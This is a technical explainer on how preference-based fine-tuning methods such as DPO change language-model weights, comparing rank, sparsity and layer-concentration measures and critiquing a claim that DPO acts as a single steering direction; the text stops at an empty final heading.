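# Low-rank weight changes in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

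## How preference-based fine-tuning changes a model's weights

In preference-based fine-tuning, developers train a language model on comparisons between a better and a worse response to a prompt, so that it learns to favour the better one. They usually do this after training the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text (pretraining) and then on examples of good answers.

Each of these stages adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most of the weights are in large matrices, and different adjustments could in principle produce the same improvement in behaviour. Training might change nearly every weight a little, change a few matrices substantially and leave the rest alone, or change all the weights along the same one or two directions. Researchers disagree about which of these happens.

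### From a prompt to token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Its value at one token position and one depth is a hidden state. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each hidden state has 12,288 entries.

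A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both in detail. Attention moves information between positions using four weight matrices. The query and key matrices ($W_q$ and $W_k$) determine how strongly each position draws on the ones before it, and the value and output matrices ($W_v$ and $W_o$) determine what it takes from them and how that enters the hidden state. The MLP works on each position separately. In the basic design, one matrix, $W_{in}$, maps the hidden state to a longer vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix, $W_{out}$, maps the result back to the original length.

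After the last layer the model has to turn a hidden state $h$ into a prediction. It holds one more vector $e_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, the token's output embedding. The dot product of $e_t$ and $h$ is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(e_t \cdot h)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(e_{t'} \cdot h)}$$

Because $h$ is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with a direct contribution from every attention and MLP block. A weight change in any layer can therefore shift the final probabilities, directly and by changing the inputs to later layers, so we cannot tell from a model's answers where its weights changed.

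### Imitation, comparison and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses. The loss for a response is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. Training computes the gradient of the loss (how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight) and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected by a person or another model. Unlike an SFT example, it therefore includes information about a worse answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete open recipe whose models are now often studied. For most of the pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated four responses to a prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating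 became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from those rated lower. The model with 8 billion weights trained on 271,409 pairs, many of which contained only text from other models.

The older way of using comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives a response a single score. Finally, the language model generated new responses to 31,000 prompts, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the score. PPO training of this kind normally includes a penalty for drifting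 from the SFT model, equal to a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF objective itself. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi_{ref}$ for the reference model, normally the SFT model in its fixed state. For any reward function $r$, the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty is

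$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, uses only the difference between two rewards. It puts the probability that the chosen response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. So $Z(x)$ cancels, and a loss on the language model alone remains:

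$$L_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\hat r$ is its implicit reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over preference pairs. The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla L_{DPO} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight of the pair}}\ \underbrace{\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}\Big]$$

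Each pair's weight is a number between 0 and 1. At the first step the model is identical to its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. When the chosen response's implicit reward is 4 higher than the rejected response's, the weight is 0.018; when it is 4 lower, the weight is 0.982. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

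The second part sets the direction in which the weights move. Its term for the chosen response is the same update that SFT on that response would give, and DPO subtracts the corresponding update for the rejected one. If chosen and rejected responses differ in similar ways from pair to pair, say in tone, the differences between their updates might also point in similar directions in weight space. This is an intuitive reason to expect the weights to change along few directions, but it needs to be tested by measuring them.

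The DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses, so training can widen the gap while both become less likely. In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) observed this on Mistral-7B, where the average likelihood of the chosen responses fell during DPO training as the gap widened. They attribute the fall to the rejected term in the loss. They expect its gradient to become very large as the rejected response's probability nears zero, which would also make the chosen response less likely because the two share tokens. The claim about very large gradients is doubtful in general, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits stays bounded under a softmax, but the observed fall does not depend on that claim.

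DPO also takes less compute than PPO. In a comparison by Lambert and colleagues, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one. The average scores were similar, though PPO's was slightly lower and PPO had not been tuned much. The DPO models that Lambert and colleagues released use a variant of the loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, so measurements on "Tülu DPO" may not apply to DPO in general.

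Three relatives of DPO appear often in the same literature:

- KTO, from *KTO* (2024), needs no pairs, only a label on each response as desirable or undesirable.
- SimPO, from *SimPO* (2024), drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and requires the chosen response to win by a target margin.
- ORPO, from *ORPO* (2024), also does without a reference model and adds to the SFT loss a term that compares the odds of the two responses.

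### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of the recent evidence on weight changes comes from a different kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In the Tülu 3 recipe, a response earned a reward of 10 if it answered a mathematics problem correctly or met a checkable instruction, and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts had no preference labels. Outside Tülu 3, RLVR usually uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model generates a group of responses to one prompt, and GRPO makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The group average replaces the additional network that PPO needs to estimate the expected reward.

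RLVR resembles DPO in that both raise the probability of some responses and lower that of others, but results on RLVR are only indirect evidence about preference training. RLVR rewards correctness, which may require different changes than tone or helpfulness would. It also trains the model on text the model has just generated, whereas DPO ordinarily uses a fixed set of pairs. This second difference may matter a good deal for the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, conjecture that reinforcement learning leaves so many individual weights unchanged mainly because the training text is close to what the model would generate anyway. The text in a preference dataset may or may not be.

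Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO as reinforcement learning, along with PPO and GRPO. However, their table of models lists the first four as neither on-policy (training on the current model's own samples) nor online (collecting new samples as training proceeds). A headline claim about "RL" may therefore be based on either group, which makes it easy to confuse the two.

### The weight update and its directions

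The weight update for a matrix is $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$, where $W_0$ is the matrix before fine-tuning and $W_1$ is the same matrix afterwards. To isolate the effect of preference training, $W_0$ must come from the model that preference training started from. For the Tülu DPO model, this is the SFT model. Subtracting the pretrained model instead would also include the changes from SFT.

The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

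$$\Delta W = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each piece picks out the part of the input that lies along the unit vector $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $s_i$, and sends it out along the unit vector $u_i$. The $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero. A small example:

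$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix} = 2 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 0.02 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A 2 × 2 weight update with singular values 2 and 0.02 might map $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(0.02, -0.02)$, an output a hundred times smaller. This update has full rank and changes all four weights, but a single direction accounts for 99.99% of the sum of its squared entries. Measures such as numerical rank and stable rank formalise these two descriptions, and their values can differ greatly on real updates.

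Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) turns low rank from something to measure into a constraint. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze $W_0$ and train only an added product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a square matrix of width $d$, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, so the update $\Delta W = BA$ has rank at most $r$ (here $r$ is a rank, not a reward). $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from the unchanged model. A full attention matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 98,304 when $r = 4$. When Hu and colleagues applied this to the query and value matrices, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and memory use in training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. On some tasks a rank of one or two was enough.

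"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" proposed the method on the hypothesis that the change in weights during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank". Its results show that a low-rank update can be sufficient for the tasks it tested, which were supervised ones such as summarization and writing database queries. They do not show that training without the constraint would produce a low-rank update. The rank of a LoRA update is not evidence of this either, because the developer sets its maximum in advance.

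### What is in dispute

The first question is whether preference-based fine-tuning changes a model's weights along only a few directions and in only a few layers when every weight is free to change. If it does, the second question is whether the preference objective is the reason.

The cost of training depends on how many directions and layers fine-tuning needs to change. If a few directions suffice, LoRA at a very small rank loses little performance, and if a few layers suffice, developers can freeze the others. Merging models, where developers average the weights of several fine-tuned versions or add their updates together, is also easier to reason about if each update occupies a small and known set of directions. Merging made little difference even in a simple case, when Lambert and colleagues averaged SFT runs that differed only in their random seed. The best merged model scored 60.2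 against 60.1 for the best single run at 8 billion weights, and 72.5 against 72.6 at 70 billion.

A low-rank weight change would also be easier to audit. Someone who wants to know what a developer's fine-tuning did to a model, such as whether it introduced a hidden behaviour, could inspect a handful of directions far more easily than billions of separate numbers. A low-rank change would fit the claim that alignment is shallow, meaning that it leaves the pretrained model mostly as it was. It would not prove that claim, because even a rank-one change to a single matrix can alter a model's output on every prompt.

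## What it means for a weight change to be low-rank, sparse or concentrated

Researchers who call a weight update low-rank, sparse or concentrated may have measured any of at least seven quantities. Some describe a single matrix, some describe a layer or the whole model, and one requires running the model to measure it.

Three hypothetical updates to a 4096-by-4096 matrix show how much the measures can differ. Attention matrices in models with 7 or 8 billion weights are often this size.

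- Matrix (a) has one singular value of 1 and 4,095 singular values of 0.01.
- Matrix (b) has one nonzero entry in each row and each column, all of equal size, and zeros everywhere else.
- Matrix (c) is the outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors that contain no zeros.

| | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank, as a share of the maximum | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |
| Stable rank | 1.41 | 4,096 | 1 |
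| Top direction's share of the squared singular values | 71% | 0.02% | 100% |
| Top direction's share of the plain sum of singular values | 2.4% | 0.02% | 100% |
| Update sparsity | depends on the singular vectors | 99.98% | 0% |

Matrices (b) and (c) show that sparsity and low rank are independent. Matrix (b) changes almost none of the weights but acts equally on all 4,096 directions, while matrix (c) changes every weight but acts on only one direction.

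### Numerical rank

A tiny perturbation can change the exact rank of a matrix, as Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) note in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*. Even rounding can do this. When matrix (c) is added to weights in a 16-bit format and the result is rounded, the rounding errors vary from entry to entry and usually give the weight change small nonzero singular values in the other 4,095 directions. Researchers therefore count only the singular values above some tolerance, and this count is called the numerical rank.

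The tolerance matters a great deal. PyTorch, a widely used software library, has the default

$$\tau = \max(m, n) \times s_1 \times \epsilon$$

for an $m$-by-$n$ matrix with largest singular value $s_1$, where $\epsilon$ is the relative precision of the number format. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix in 32-bit precision, $\tau$ is about 0.0005 times $s_1$, so all the small singular values in matrix (a) count. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) uses ten times the default to keep rounding error out of the count, and matrix (a) would still have full rank. *HyperAdapt* (2025) instead counts singular values above a fixed 0.01. None of the 4,095 small values exceeds that, so matrix (a) would have rank 1. If someone doubled the whole update, its rank would jump to 4,096 although its shape had not changed. Mukherjee and colleagues do not give a tolerance for the near-full ranks that they report on released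 models.

An update with low numerical rank can be stored as two thin matrices, as in LoRA, with almost no loss. Full numerical rank rules this out, but it is little evidence of what training did, because random noise also has full rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that, with a tolerance of 1% of the largest singular value, an SFT update had 97% of full rank, while the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise, had 99.6%.

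### Stable rank and the competing energy ratios

Stable rank gives each direction a weight according to its strength:

$$\text{sr}(\Delta W) = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots}{s_1^2} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2^2}$$

The numerator is the squared Frobenius norm, or the sum of the squared entries, which researchers often call the energy of the matrix. The denominator is the square of the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. For matrix (a), the stable rank is $1 + 4095 \times 0.01^2 = 1.41$. Stable rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, and it varies continuously with the matrix, which makes it "more suitable for numerical applications" according to *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015).

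If hidden states pointed in random directions, the energy of an update would be proportional to the average squared length of the change in the matrix's output. The top direction in matrix (a) would then account for 71% of that average. Real hidden states do not point in random directions, so the top direction of a real update may account for much more or much less of the change in output than its share of the energy.

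That share is the inverse of the stable rank: $1/1.41 = 71\%$. However, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, define the "energy ratio" of the top direction without squaring anything:

$$\frac{s_1^2}{\sum_i s_i^2} = \frac{1}{1.4095} = 71\% \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{s_1}{\sum_i s_i} = \frac{1}{41.95} = 2.4\%$$

The two results for matrix (a) differ by a factor of 30 because squaring turns each 0.01 into 0.0001. The 4,095 small values therefore add only 0.41 to the denominator of the squared ratio, compared with 40.95 for the plain ratio. The plain ratio cannot exceed the squared one, so a plain ratio of 20% means that the share of the energy is at least 20%. This lower bound is of little use when the plain ratio is 2%, since one direction could still hold most of the energy.

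Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, use another version, the top direction's share of the unsquared norm. This is the square root of the energy share, or 84% for matrix (a). They report 11.4% for one DPO run on mathematics data. If all the matrices in that model were alike, this would correspond to an energy share of about 1.3%, so mistaking the 11.4% for an energy share would overstate the concentration almost ninefold.

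A direction can stand out clearly even if it holds a small share of the energy. If the small singular values in matrix (a) were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the top direction would be 20 times as strong as any other but would hold only 9% of the energy. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) similarly warns that, measured by Frobenius error, a matrix of zeros can approximate a noisy matrix almost as well as the noisy matrix's one strong direction does.

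Noise is a better baseline for judging rank than the size of the matrix. A 4096-by-4096 matrix of independent Gaussian noise has a stable rank of only about 1,024, because its largest singular value is about twice the root mean square of all its singular values. In the SFT update examined in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, stable rank was 4.5 times lower than in the noise matrix. The top direction held 4.2% of the energy, 6.6 times its share in noise. The update's numerical rank, however, was close to that of noise.

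So a low stable rank supports the claim that a few directions are much stronger than the rest, but it does not show that the rest are negligible. Capturing 90% of the energy of matrix (a) takes 2,687 directions. Researchers sometimes report this count instead of stable rank, with a threshold of 90% or 95%. *Behemoth* (2026), a study of removing knowledge from small models trained on synthetic data, found that 95% of a single edit fitted into fewer than 40 of 256 directions. But restricting training to some blocks could cut the count by a factor of ten and still give a similar outcome, and the study concludes that the count is a poor guide to choosing a rank for LoRA.

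The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, but the stable rank of a sum can be far larger than the sum of the stable ranks. For example, adding a rank-one matrix that cancels the top direction of matrix (a) raises the stable rank from 1.41 to 4,095. The stable ranks of an SFT update and a DPO update therefore put no useful limit on the stable rank of the two combined, which is another reason to measure preference training from the checkpoint where it started.

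Ipsen and Saibaba point out that some authors call stable rank the "effective rank" or even the "numerical rank". Others divide the singular values by their sum and use "effective rank" for the exponential of the entropy of the resulting values, which is about 3,760 for matrix (a). Readers therefore need the formula to know which quantity a paper reports.

### Functional rank

Functional rank is the number of leading directions that someone must keep to reproduce the behaviour of the fine-tuned model. No formula on the singular values gives it. Researchers decompose the update to each matrix, keep the first $k$ directions, add them to the original weights and test the resulting model. Cai and colleagues do this with $k = 1$ and with various percentages of the directions. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) keeps the top 1%, which would be 41 directions in a 4096-by-4096 matrix. Both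 first stretch the part they keep until its Frobenius norm matches that of the full update:

$$\widehat{\Delta W}_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\lVert \Delta W_k \rVert_F}\, \Delta W_k$$

For matrix (a) with $k = 1$, this multiplies the top direction by 1.19. For matrix (b), it would multiply a single direction by 64, and the choice of direction would be arbitrary because all the singular values are equal. At the 11.4% that Cai and colleagues report for DPO, the factor is almost nine. A successful test shows that the amplified direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but not that the direction was responsible for the behaviour at the strength training gave it.

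The test's result also depends on how it is scored. Cai and colleagues divide the reconstructed model's accuracy by the fully trained model's accuracy. If the original model solves 60% of the problems and the trained model solves 80%, a reconstruction identical to the original model scores 75%. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* measures recovery relative to the starting model, so its score counts only the gain from training.

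If an update has low functional rank, a much smaller update can replace it and keep the behaviour in question. Cai and colleagues, for example, claim that one direction per matrix recovers nearly all the reasoning gains of RLVR. This claim covers only the behaviours tested. A direction that preserves accuracy in mathematics might lose a change in how the model refuses requests.

The share of energy a truncated update keeps is an unreliable guide to model performance, so it can't replace testing the model. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), truncating the updates of small models to 50 directions per matrix kept about 88% of the energy, but the models performed at chance. Performance began to recover only at 80 to 100 directions, apparently because the weak directions had a combined effect across matrices. In a personal research project on preference training, *Low Stable-Rank Structure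 in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, Basu (2026) found an average stable rank of 3.6 in adapters with a maximum rank of 128. Stable rank had almost no correlation with the margin by which the models favoured chosen responses. This is at most a hint that stable rank is a similarly poor guide to behaviour, because the project covered only five checkpoints.

### Update sparsity

Update sparsity is the share of individual weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged:

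$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changed weights}}{\text{number of weights}}$$

Highly sparse updates are useful in distributed reinforcement learning, where the machines that train the model must keep sending new weights to the machines that generate responses. The training machines can send only the weights that changed and their positions. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) builds on this idea. Sparsity does not help compress an update into a few directions, as matrix (b) shows.

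Whether a weight counts as unchanged depends heavily on the number format. Most released models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant digits. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) explains that a weight in this format changes only if the update exceeds about half the gap to the next representable number. This threshold is roughly the weight's size divided by 256, or somewhat less than 0.0001 for a weight of 0.02. In Mukherjee and colleagues' own DPO run, the learning rate peaked at 0.0000005. Under Adam, the usual optimizer, a single step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so one step would have been over a hundred times too small to register. Such steps have an effect only if the training software adds them up in a more precise copy of the weights and they do not cancel.

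*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity* attributes the sparsity to this rounding combined with low learning rates, and cites a finding that training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminates it. *The Path Not Taken* treats precision as amplifying an existing bias in which weights reinforcement learning changes. Both accounts could be right, since rounding could create the exact zeros while the bias determines where they fall. Both papers concern RLVR, but the rounding rule also applies to DPO, so with either method a weight that appears unchanged may have received updates too small to survive rounding.

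In addition to the rounding, researchers set a tolerance for deciding whether a weight has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are closer together than this for weights smaller than about 0.002, so some real changes are counted as no change. One KTO model in their study has a sparsity of 96.0% at this tolerance and 71.8% at a tolerance a thousand times smaller.

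### Concentration in layers

An update is concentrated in layers if a few of them account for most of the change. One way to measure this is each layer's share of the total energy:

$$\text{share of layer } \ell = \frac{\sum_{W \in \ell} \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2}{\sum_{\text{all } W} \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2}$$

In a model with 32 layers, an even spread would give each layer about 3% of the total change. Concentration can also be measured by computing update sparsity layer by layer, as *Sparsity Curse* (2026) does for RLVR and SFT models. The two measures can disagree because a layer may have few changed weights but large changes in those weights. Neither measure depends on rank. Every matrix in a model could receive a rank-one update of equal size, or a single layer could receive a full-rank update while the others stayed fixed.

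If most layers barely change, a developer can store the update by saving only the layers that changed substantially. The size of a layer's change is weak evidence that the layer produces the new behaviour. Matrix (c), $uv^\top$, turns a hidden state $h$ into the change $u\,(v \cdot h)$. If the hidden states on ordinary prompts are perpendicular to $v$, the output on those prompts does not change, however large the entries of $uv^\top$ are. A small change in an early layer can also have a large effect through the layers that follow.

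Finding out whether a layer causes a behaviour requires intervening on it. Researchers can restore the layer to its original weights and see whether the behaviour disappears, which tests whether the change is necessary. They can also copy only that layer's update into the original model and see whether the behaviour appears, which tests whether it is sufficient. Cai and colleagues use the second kind of test on groups of modules. Even a positive result would not show that training had to use those layers. In *Behemoth*, fine-tuning different sets of blocks could lead to similar edits.

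### A low-dimensional path through all the parameters

The remaining notion treats all the weights of a model as one very long vector $\theta$ and asks where this vector goes during training. The path is confined to a $d$-dimensional subspace if every checkpoint satisfies

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + P z_t$$

where $P$ is a fixed matrix with $d$ columns and $z_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers that changes over time. A single finished update always fits, with $d = 1$, because it is only one vector. The dimension becomes informative when there are many checkpoints or several training runs to compare.

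This is a different property from low rank in each matrix. If every matrix in a model moves steadily along its own fixed copy of matrix (b), the whole model follows a straight line, so the path has one dimension, yet the update to each matrix has rank 4,096. If 200 matrices instead each receive a rank-one update, specifying all the updates takes about 1.6 million independent numbers, 8,191 for each matrix. If the directions of these updates also rotate during training, the path can spread over a new dimension at every checkpoint while each matrix's update remains rank-one. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* describes a case of the first type, with a simple structure across the whole model and effectively full-rank changes in each matrix.

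Much of the older evidence concerns a related quantity, intrinsic dimension. To measure it, researchers choose $P$ at random, keep it fixed and train only $z$. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) reached this level by training 200 numbers when they fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) cites an intrinsic dimension of 1,861 on the same task for BERT-base, an older model with 110 million weights.

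A low intrinsic dimension helps to explain why a few thousand examples can be enough to tune a very large model. Like the success of LoRA, however, it shows that a constrained search can find a good solution, not that unconstrained training stays within a small subspace. It also does not imply that the weight change is low-rank or sparse, because a random $P$ generally spreads even a single number's effect over nearly all the weights in every matrix. Researchers have to record the checkpoints of ordinary training to show that it follows a low-dimensional path. If it does, they may be able to store the checkpoints in less space or predict later ones from earlier ones.

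### The claim each measure can support

| Measure | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank | A low value: a few directions can store the update almost exactly | A high value may reflect noise or rounding |
| Stable rank | A low value: a few directions are much stronger than the rest | Whether the weaker directions matter |
| Top direction's share of energy | One direction holds this much of the squared change | How strongly real hidden states activate it |
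| Top direction's share of the plain sum | The share rose or fell during training | A low value can hide a dominant direction |
| Functional rank | This many directions, often amplified, reproduce the tested behaviour | Other behaviours, and the effect at the original strength |
| Update sparsity | This share of the stored weights did not change, at this precision and tolerance | Rank, and changes too small to register |
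| Concentration in layers | Most of the change lies in these layers | Whether these layers cause the behaviour |
| Dimension of the training path | A few numbers describe how the whole model moved | The rank of the change in each matrix |
| Intrinsic dimension | Training a few numbers is enough for most of the performance | Where unconstrained training goes |

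## Does preference training push hidden states in one shared direction?

The most explicit argument that DPO changes a model along a single direction concerns hidden states, not weights. For a given input, the activation shift is the fine-tuned model's hidden state minus the original model's, taken at the same token and depth. If the shifts for all inputs were roughly the same vector, DPO would amount to activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the hidden states while the model runs.

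*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) claims that DPO pushes hidden states in one shared direction, and supports this with a derivation and with measurements on LLaMA-2-7B. The derivation is correct for a single token in a single preference pair, but extending it to whole responses and mixed datasets requires an assumption that the paper does not test. The measurements suggest a shared shift in the trained model, but they provide almost no evidence about the rank of the weight update.

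### From two token embeddings to one vector

Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful, the chosen response begins with "Sorry" and the rejected one begins with "Sure". Call these two tokens $w$ and $l$. Both tokens follow the same prompt, so they share a hidden state $h$ and a softmax denominator, which cancels when we subtract their log-probabilities:

$$\log p(w|x) - \log p(l|x) = h(x) \cdot v, \qquad v = e_w - e_l$$

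The gap is therefore the inner product of the hidden state with the difference between two output embeddings. The DPO loss for this one-token comparison depends on $h$ only through the gap, since the reference model's gap is a constant. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

$$\nabla_h L = -\beta\, \sigma\big(-\beta\,(h \cdot v - \text{reference gap})\big)\, v$$

The gradient is $-v$ times a positive number that varies from prompt to prompt, so moving $h$ against the gradient always moves it in the direction of $v$.

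Each preference pair has its own $v$. Raina and colleagues argue that if these vectors cluster around a few behavioural attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, then the updates they produce will span only a few dimensions. They conclude that DPO adds roughly one vector to the hidden state:

$$h_{DPO}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha v^\star$$

### Whole responses and changing token pairs

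The cancellation needs both tokens to follow exactly the same text. Two responses to a prompt meet this condition only up to and including the first token at which they differ. After that, the model is reading different text in each response, so the hidden states and the denominators are different too. For any single token $y$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the hidden state that predicts it is

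$$\nabla_h \log p(y) = e_y - \sum_t p(t)\, e_t$$

or the token's embedding minus the average embedding under the model's current prediction. Where the responses first differ, DPO subtracts two such gradients with the same average, which leaves $v$. At every later position there is only one token, and nothing cancels. If two responses of 200 tokens each first differ at their third token, the loss has a gradient at 395 final-layer hidden states: one that the responses share and 197 more in each of them. The identity describes one of the 395.

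Training also moves hidden states only by changing weights shared by all prompts, and the gradients of those weight matrices differ in form from the gradients of the hidden states. A weight update that raises $h \cdot v$ on one prompt can move $h$ in a direction quite different from $v$, as long as that direction has a positive inner product with $v$.

A bigger problem is that $v$ changes with the token pair. Suppose the chosen responses are the correct one-word answers to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" The first question gives $v = e_{Yes} - e_{No}$ and the second gives the opposite vector, so no fixed shift can widen both gaps. Any dataset that rewards correct answers will contain pairs like this. In many other pairs, the first difference will be incidental wording, such as "The" against "A", that has little to do with why one response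 was better.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, reproduce the derivation but apply the identity only to one next token and a fixed pair of candidates. They note that it does not imply a common direction once the pair varies. For whole responses, they say it is exact only at the point where the responses diverge. The fixed vector $v^\star$, they add, depends on a further local approximation, in which the model responds linearly to small changes. They use a single direction as the starting point for their own steering method, but consider it too limited for behaviour that depends on context.

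Raina and colleagues describe the steering signal as largely independent of the input. To support this, they computed the DPO gradient at a grid of points around one prompt's hidden state and found that the gradients were parallel. But the formula above implies this result for any model, including an untrained one, when $v$ is held fixed. A test of the claim needs to vary the preference pair rather than the hidden state.

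The remaining assumption in the derivation is that the vectors cluster. Raina and colleagues say that a later spectral analysis verifies this, but that analysis decomposes activation shifts, not the embedding differences. Someone could check the assumption directly with little compute by taking the first differing tokens from every pair in the dataset, looking up their output embeddings, and computing the singular values of the differences. Even if the vectors did cluster around helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, we would expect about three directions, not one.

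If DPO literally added the same vector $\alpha v^\star$ to every final hidden state, it would add the constant $\alpha\, e_t \cdot v^\star$ to the logit of token $t$ in every context. Each token in the vocabulary would then have a fixed bonus or penalty. Suppose the bonus for "Sorry" exceeds that for "Sure" by 4, and these are the only two possible openings. On a request for a weapon recipe, the probability of "Sorry" might rise from 50% to 98%. On a request for a bread recipe, it would rise from 0.1% to about 5%, so the model would refuse one harmless request in twenty. A well-trained model does better by responding differently to the two prompts.

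Raina and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the size of the shift vary, so that $\Delta h(x) \approx \alpha(x)\, v^\star$. The model can then leave the hidden states for the bread recipe almost unchanged by keeping $\alpha(x)$ near zero. But $\alpha(x)$ is then the part of the change that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the direction of $v^\star$ does not explain how the model computes $\alpha(x)$.

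### What the measurements on LLaMA-2-7B found

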